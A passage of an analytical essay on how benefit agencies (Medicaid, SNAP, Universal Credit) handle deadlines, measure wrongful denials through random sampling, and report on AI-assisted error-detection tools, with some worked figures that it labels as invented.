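During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept people enrolled in Medicaid. States began ending coverage again in April 2023. By September 2024 more than 25 million people had lost it, and 69% of those terminations were procedural, according to the tracker kept by the health policy organisation KFF. This means that over 17 million people lost coverage without the state finding them ineligible. Many of them may have ignored the renewal letter because they already had other insurance, so the share of procedural terminations is an upper limit on the harm.

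The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 adds another requirement that people can fail by not replying. Most adults who get Medicaid through its expansion to people on low incomes will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or prove they are exempt. States must start enforcing it by January 2027 unless the federal government gives them longer.

The Act requires states to check reliable data first, such as payroll records, and to avoid asking people for proof where possible. For someone with a regular job, this can work like approve-only automation. But payroll data don't show a cash job or unpaid care for a disabled parent. People in these situations get a notice and have 30 days to respond. Those already enrolled keep their coverage during that time, and the state must check whether they qualify for Medicaid by another route before ending coverage.

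These are better protections than Indiana offered, but the Act doesn't require a caseworker to look at the file before the state closes it, so a lost reply could still end someone's coverage. To show how well the automatic checks work, a state would need to publish how many people the checks confirmed, how many had to send proof and how many lost coverage without replying. A single compliance rate wouldn't distinguish people who weren't working from people whose letters were lost.

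### What happens when time runs out

Agencies have good reasons to set deadlines. Some applicants find work, move away or change their minds without telling the agency, and their open files take up staff time. Evidence also goes out of date, and pay stubs from January are poor evidence of income in June. A deadline prompts people to reply, and it gives those who can't satisfy the agency a decision they can appeal.

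A deadline doesn't have to end in a refusal. Suppose 1,000 files reach the deadline without a recorded reply, half of the applicants qualify, the benefit is $200 a month, and a caseworker's review costs $50. These figures and the response rates in the table are invented.

| Default | Result for the 500 who qualify | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | All lose the benefit unless they appeal or reapply | Up to $100,000 a month in lost benefits, plus staff time for new applications |
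| 30 more days | 150 reply, and 350 face the same deadline again | A month's delay for those 150, and 1,000 files still open |
| Provisional benefit | All are paid while the agency waits | $200,000 a month, half of it to people who don't qualify |
| Review before closure | Caseworkers resolve 300 cases, and 200 are still refused | $50,000 in staff time |

An extension is easy to grant and helps someone who is waiting for an employer to find a document, but it doesn't help Carmen if her pay stub is already in the wrong folder. It can also harm people who would rather get a refusal they can appeal than wait another month for a decision.

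Provisional benefits suit renewals better than first applications. An agency may know almost nothing about a new applicant, but it has already approved a person seeking renewal once, and stopping that person's benefits may interrupt medical treatment or leave them without food.

In this example, review costs about $167 for each eligible person it helps, which is less than one month's benefit. But it works only if the caseworker can search for unfiled documents and, as Brazil's instruction requires, decide the case on the papers she has. An office that can review 60 cases a day would also need about 17 working days to review the 1,000 files, even if it had no other cases.

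Software can shorten that list by looking for signs that a person has tried to respond or never received the request. These include an uploaded document that no one has opened, returned mail, a missed call from the person's number and a booked appointment. If 250 of the 1,000 files have such a sign, reviewing only those costs $12,500. The agency could send the people in the other 750 cases a final reminder through a different channel and then close their files.

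Some of those closures will still be wrong, so the agency should let people reopen a file for a month or two without starting again. If Carmen sends her pay stub three weeks late, a caseworker could add it to the existing application and pay her from the original filing date. The agency would have to accept some late evidence and make some back payments, but people like Carmen would not have to apply again, as many San Francisco households did.

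## Finding people who were wrongly rejected

Reopening a closed file helps applicants who come back. Those who don't drop out of the caseload, so the agency's routine figures on payments and renewals no longer cover them. The agency has to investigate separately to learn how many of them qualified.

### What appeals leave out

Suppose an agency wrongly denies 1,000 people in a year. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the agency learns of 80 mistakes. Another 20 people lose appeals they should have won, and 900 never appeal.

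An official who sees 80 successful appeals can't work out that 1,000 people were wrongly denied without knowing what share of them appealed, and the appeal records don't contain that. If 40% had appealed instead of 10%, the same 80 successful appeals would point to only 250 wrongful denials. If the agency's letters become harder to understand and the appeal rate drops from 10% to 5%, successful appeals fall from 80 to 40, even though the agency refuses just as many eligible people as before.

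Appeals probably also give a distorted picture of why people are wrongly rejected. An applicant knows what to contest if the letter lists a wage she never earned, but she may believe the refusal is correct if she qualified through a program she has never heard of, as Marie Noon did in Michigan. An agency that fixed only the rules that lead to successful appeals would leave errors that applicants can't recognize in place.

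Britain's DWP publishes an estimate of "unfulfilled eligibility", the extra money claimants could have received if they had given it the correct information. DWP bases this on the same data as its fraud estimates, which leaves out people turned away at the start, so it doesn't measure wrongful refusal.

### Reviewing a random sample

A sound check starts with a random sample of files, much as German revenue offices select some tax returns at random. The agency should sample denials, approvals and expired cases separately. Expired cases need their own sample because a database may not count them as denials. Sampling approvals lets the agency estimate how many people it paid wrongly, and mixing them with the other files keeps reviewers from assuming that every case they see ended in a refusal.

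Before the review, a clerk removes the earlier decision, the notice and any score the software produced, so that they can't influence the reviewer. The reviewer then decides the case from the applicant's facts and the rules in force at the time. Reviewers should apply the same full checklist to staff and automated decisions. Veterans Affairs did not apply a full checklist to its automated grants.

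Reviewers can never be fully blinded to the original decision, because a file that ends with an unanswered request looks like a refusal whatever the clerk removes. Such a file also contains too little to decide on. If Carmen Ortiz Bello never received the letter asking for her last pay stub, a reviewer who reads only her file will find an empty income field and confirm the denial, so someone has to phone her. According to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system for financial year ending 2021*, British reviewers checking benefits in payment already look at the data the department holds and then contact the claimant. People who have been refused have less reason to answer, so the agency should promise to backdate payments to the original filing date for anyone it finds eligible.

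Reviewers won't be able to reach some applicants. Suppose they find 20 wrongful denials in 456 files but can't contact 60 of the other applicants. The error rate is 4.4% if none of the 60 qualified and 17.5% if all did. The agency should publish both figures, because counting the 60 as correct denials would assume the decisions were right, which is what the review is meant to check.

Reviewers' own mistakes also distort the result. If 5% of denials are wrong and reviewers misjudge 5% of all files, they will report an error rate of about 9.5%, and about half of the errors they report will be denials that were correct. A second reviewer should therefore decide some of the files again without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

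The number of files depends on the precision the agency wants. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

To estimate a 5% error rate within 2 percentage points, the agency needs about 456 files (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004). Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many.

A sample of that size gives only rough estimates for small groups. If people without an address make up 5% of denials, about 23 of the 456 files will be theirs. If seven of those denials are wrong, the estimated error rate is 30%, with a margin of about 19 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 323 files from that group alone, or around 200 if the agency denied only 500 such people in the year. An agency therefore has to decide in advance which groups it is worried about and sample them separately.

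The table shows invented results for an agency that reviews 456 files of each type.

| Type of case | Cases in the year | Wrong in the sample | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial on the merits | 40,000 | 23 | 5% (± 2) | 2,000 |
| Procedural denial | 15,000 | 91 | 20% (± 4) | 3,000 |
| Expired | 5,000 | 137 | 30% (± 4) | 1,500 |
| Approval | 60,000 | 23 | 5% (± 2) | 3,000 |

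Pooling the three samples of people who got nothing gives an error rate of 18%. This is too high, because expired cases are a third of the files reviewed but only a twelfth of all the cases in which people got nothing. Weighting each sample by the number of cases it represents gives a rate of 11%. Based on the sample of approvals, about 57,000 of the approved applicants qualified. About 6,500 of those who got nothing also qualified, so the agency turned away roughly one eligible applicant in ten.

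### Two error rates in American food assistance

The United States measures errors in SNAP refusals every year, but it counts wrongful refusals together with faulty letters and late decisions. Far more money depends on the payment error rate, which was 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026) divides this rate into overpayments worth 9.28% of benefits and underpayments worth 1.33%. Each state reviews about 1,000 cases a year to calculate its rate, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026).

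USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) lists a national case and procedural error rate of 43.81% for refusals and removals in the 2024 fiscal year. State rates ranged from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. In June 2026, this was still the latest national rate available to FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, which expected the 2025 figures by the end of the month.

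USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains that a case counts as an error if anything went wrong with the decision, the procedure, the notice or the timing. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't support FRAC's conclusion that a state wrongly refused or removed more than half of the eligible people. The overall rate in 2023 was 44.5%, and its components show the difference between an error and a wrongful refusal or removal.

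| What reviewers examined | Faults found |
|---|---|
| The decision itself | 17% inaccurate |
| Content of the notice | 18% inaccurate, 15% unclear, 4% without required wording |
| Timing of the decision | 13% late, 3% early |
| Delivery of the notice | 7% not sent, 4% late |
| Request for verification | 17% inaccurate |
| Notice of a missed interview | 17% inaccurate |

The 17% in the first row is the closest figure to a national rate of wrongful denial, although it also covers people who lost benefits they already had. It probably misses many wrongly denied applicants. According to FRAC, when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records a failure to complete it, and the denial counts as proper. Missed interviews made up about 60% of denials in Los Angeles County, so this could exclude many people. FRAC also describes the 2024 rate as four times the payment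 error rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of cases and the second a share of money.

Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that Michigan's payment error rate of 9.89% would cost the state about $300 million in the 2028 fiscal year. Its case and procedural error rate was 49.83% in 2024, but they note that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty. According to FRAC, a state must submit an improvement plan if its case and procedural error rate is above the national average, but that threshold rises as states make more errors overall. In 2024, Illinois was just below the average with a rate of 43.58%.

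The 2018 farm bill abolished federal bonuses for states that performed well, including those with low case and procedural error rates. FRAC regards this as the loss of a counterweight. But their abolition can't explain most of the deterioration, because the rate had already climbed from 23% in 2016 to 38% in 2018.

These figures don't yet include more recent harm. Bergh and Rosenbaum count over 4.5 million fewer people in SNAP since the One Big Beautiful Bill Act became law, and FRAC reports that Arizona lost half its caseload between January 2025 and February 2026. FRAC attributes the national fall to eligible people being refused or pushed away, but some of it must come from the Act's cuts to eligibility. Enrolment totals can't separate these two causes, though a random sample of the people Arizona has refused or removed since January 2025 could.

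### What states publish about their AI checks

States are buying AI tools mainly to lower the payment error rate. Michigan's is called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes it as combining AI with fixed rules to find possible errors and inconsistencies before the state approves a case. It uses Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom. David Knezek, chief operating officer of the state's health and human services department, told senators in March 2026 that the department could now direct its checks to the cases most likely to contain a payment error. He said it had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months.

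Blake attributes $150,000 in potential payment errors to all 17,500 reviews, or about $9 a review, while Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) attributes the sum to about 1,500 of them, or about $100 a review. The state hasn't disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan asked for the department's records in July. Its attorney Phil Mayer wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people whose first language isn't English.

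| State | Software | What it looks for | Results made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA | Errors and inconsistencies before approval | $150,000 in potential errors |
| Nevada | SAS risk scores, about $1 million | Decisions likely to be wrong, and the money at stake | $130,000 in monthly overpayments |
| West Virginia | The same SAS product, nearly $900,000 | The same | None reported, full operation due in early 2027 |
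| Florida | Machine learning, $4 million approved | SNAP payment errors | None reported |

Nevada's figure comes from a press release by the supplier, SAS (2026), and covers the first two months. Nevada's payment error rate was 6.22%, so a small improvement would take it below the 6% limit, and SAS puts the possible penalty at $52 million. SAS also promises the software will help families get the full amount they are due, but it gives no figure for underpayments found. According to Blake, Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. That may be true, but Nevada would know only if it had reviewed a sample of refusals.

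Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions, but none of the published results cover people who were refused. Michigan officials say their tool checks cases before money goes out, so it may not check denials, which involve no payment. A caseworker who is warned only about paying too much might also become stricter with the next applicant.

Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, advised states in an interview with Axios to try such tools in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. This could have helped Arkansas before it introduced an algorithm for home-care hours under Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued the state, found that it had never projected how large the cuts would be. Watching for sharp drops would reveal serious faults but miss small ones. If a county approves about 1,000 applications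 a month, the total can vary by 60 through chance alone, so 20 extra wrongful denials would not be noticeable.

A better test is to hide the software's warnings from caseworkers in a random tenth of cases, then have reviewers decide a sample from both groups without knowing which group each case came from. If eligible households are rejected more often when caseworkers see the warnings, the software is harming them, even if it never refuses anyone itself.

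### A million reviews of Universal Credit

Looking for errors also burdens people whose claims are correct. In 2022 DWP set up Targeted Case Review to re-examine Universal Credit claims already in payment. IBTimes UK reports that only 21% of the reviews identify payment errors, citing research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which wants the programme changed. The figure comes from DWP's own statistics, in *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

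| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims found incorrect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

About 906,000 reviews therefore found nothing wrong. The 21% includes both underpaid and overpaid claims, which the department doesn't separate. Its statistics also don't show how many people lost their benefit because they failed to reply. The figures end in March 2025, so they don't measure how well the machine-learning model DWP is now testing selects claims.

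Claimants have 14 days to send evidence and may have to find papers from years earlier, with their benefit at stake, according to a Polish-language report, *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* (Polish Express). Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab said that most claimants go through weeks of stress and then turn out to have been paid correctly. He and two colleagues published the first empirical study of the programme in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). They interviewed 22 people who had been through a review, which is enough to identify problems but not to show how common they are. One claimant has gone to court in Scotland over a demand for unredacted bank transactions and a suspended benefit. *Q for Judicial Review* (Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service, 2026) lists a hearing for August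 2026.

In response to the criticism, the department's spokesperson said that the reviews had saved taxpayers £1.7 billion, that staff would always make the decisions and that they would support vulnerable people throughout. DWP also says the reviews are not fraud investigations. In the reply IBTimes UK quotes, the spokesperson doesn't dispute the 21% or explain why so many correct claims need checking.

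The savings are still a serious argument for the reviews. DWP put them at £1.17 billion by March 2025, about £1,000 a review, although this includes overpayments it expects to have prevented in later years. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the programme found errors in fewer claims than DWP had expected in 2024–25 but saved more than planned. Reviews can therefore save money on average even when four in five find nothing. This calculation leaves out claimants' time. The Administrative Fairness Lab's proposals, which include a limit of one review per person a year, would reduce the time claimants spend on reviews without ending the programme.

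Whether 21% is a poor result depends on how often reviewers would find errors without targeting. At the outset, the department planned to test this by comparing the error rate in targeted claims with the rate in random ones, according to DWP's *TCR Update* (2022). If random reviews find errors in 10% of claims, targeting prevents many pointless checks, but at 19% it prevents very few. The comparison would also show whether the new model is better than the old selection rules.

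DWP should publish results by group as well. In February 2024 it assessed an earlier fraud model and found that referrals differed significantly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, partly because staff made the decisions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the released text was redacted, so readers couldn't tell which age groups the model singled out. It was also unclear if the model wrongly picked out disabled people more often than others.

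Estimating how common errors are takes far fewer reviews than finding individual cases. DWP sampled around 4,000 claims for its 2021 estimate of fraud and error, and carried out about 230 times as many targeted reviews in 2024–25. A random sample of refused applications, of similar size to the 2021 sample, would inconvenience few people and cover a group that neither the estimate nor the targeted reviews now include.

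### Measuring whether escalation works

An agency that starts sending more cases to caseworkers needs figures from before the change to tell whether it helped. Each of the measures below can mislead if used on its own.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials before and after | Blind review of random samples from both periods | The mix of applicants may have changed |
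| Waiting time | Days from filing to payment, separately for escalated cases | Fast automatic approvals lower the average |
| Reversal rate | Share of escalated cases in which the caseworker changes the proposed result, and share of appeals that succeed | A low rate can mean good first decisions or careless reviews |
| Outcomes for people who never reply | Follow-up of a random sample by phone, post or a later application | The hardest people to reach may be the worst off |

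Waiting times are the easiest data to collect, as long as someone records the dates. CPAG's *DWP’s targeted case review* notes that the department did not record how long it took to contact the people under review.

Comparing two periods also takes more files than measuring one. Suppose escalation cuts the wrongful denial rate from 5% to 3%. With 456 files from each period, the margins of error overlap, and the agency could easily miss the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the agency needs about 1,500 files from each period. A small office can't review that many, but several offices using the same software could pool their samples.

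People who never reply are the most likely to be missed by all the other measures. An agency could choose 200 of them at random each year, try to reach them through a channel it hadn't used, and check six months later whether they had applied again. If 50 had reapplied and 40 of those had been approved, at least some of the original closures probably deprived eligible people of several months of benefit. The 150 who hadn't reapplied would still need a call or a visit, because some will have found work and others, like Carmen, may have been waiting for a letter.
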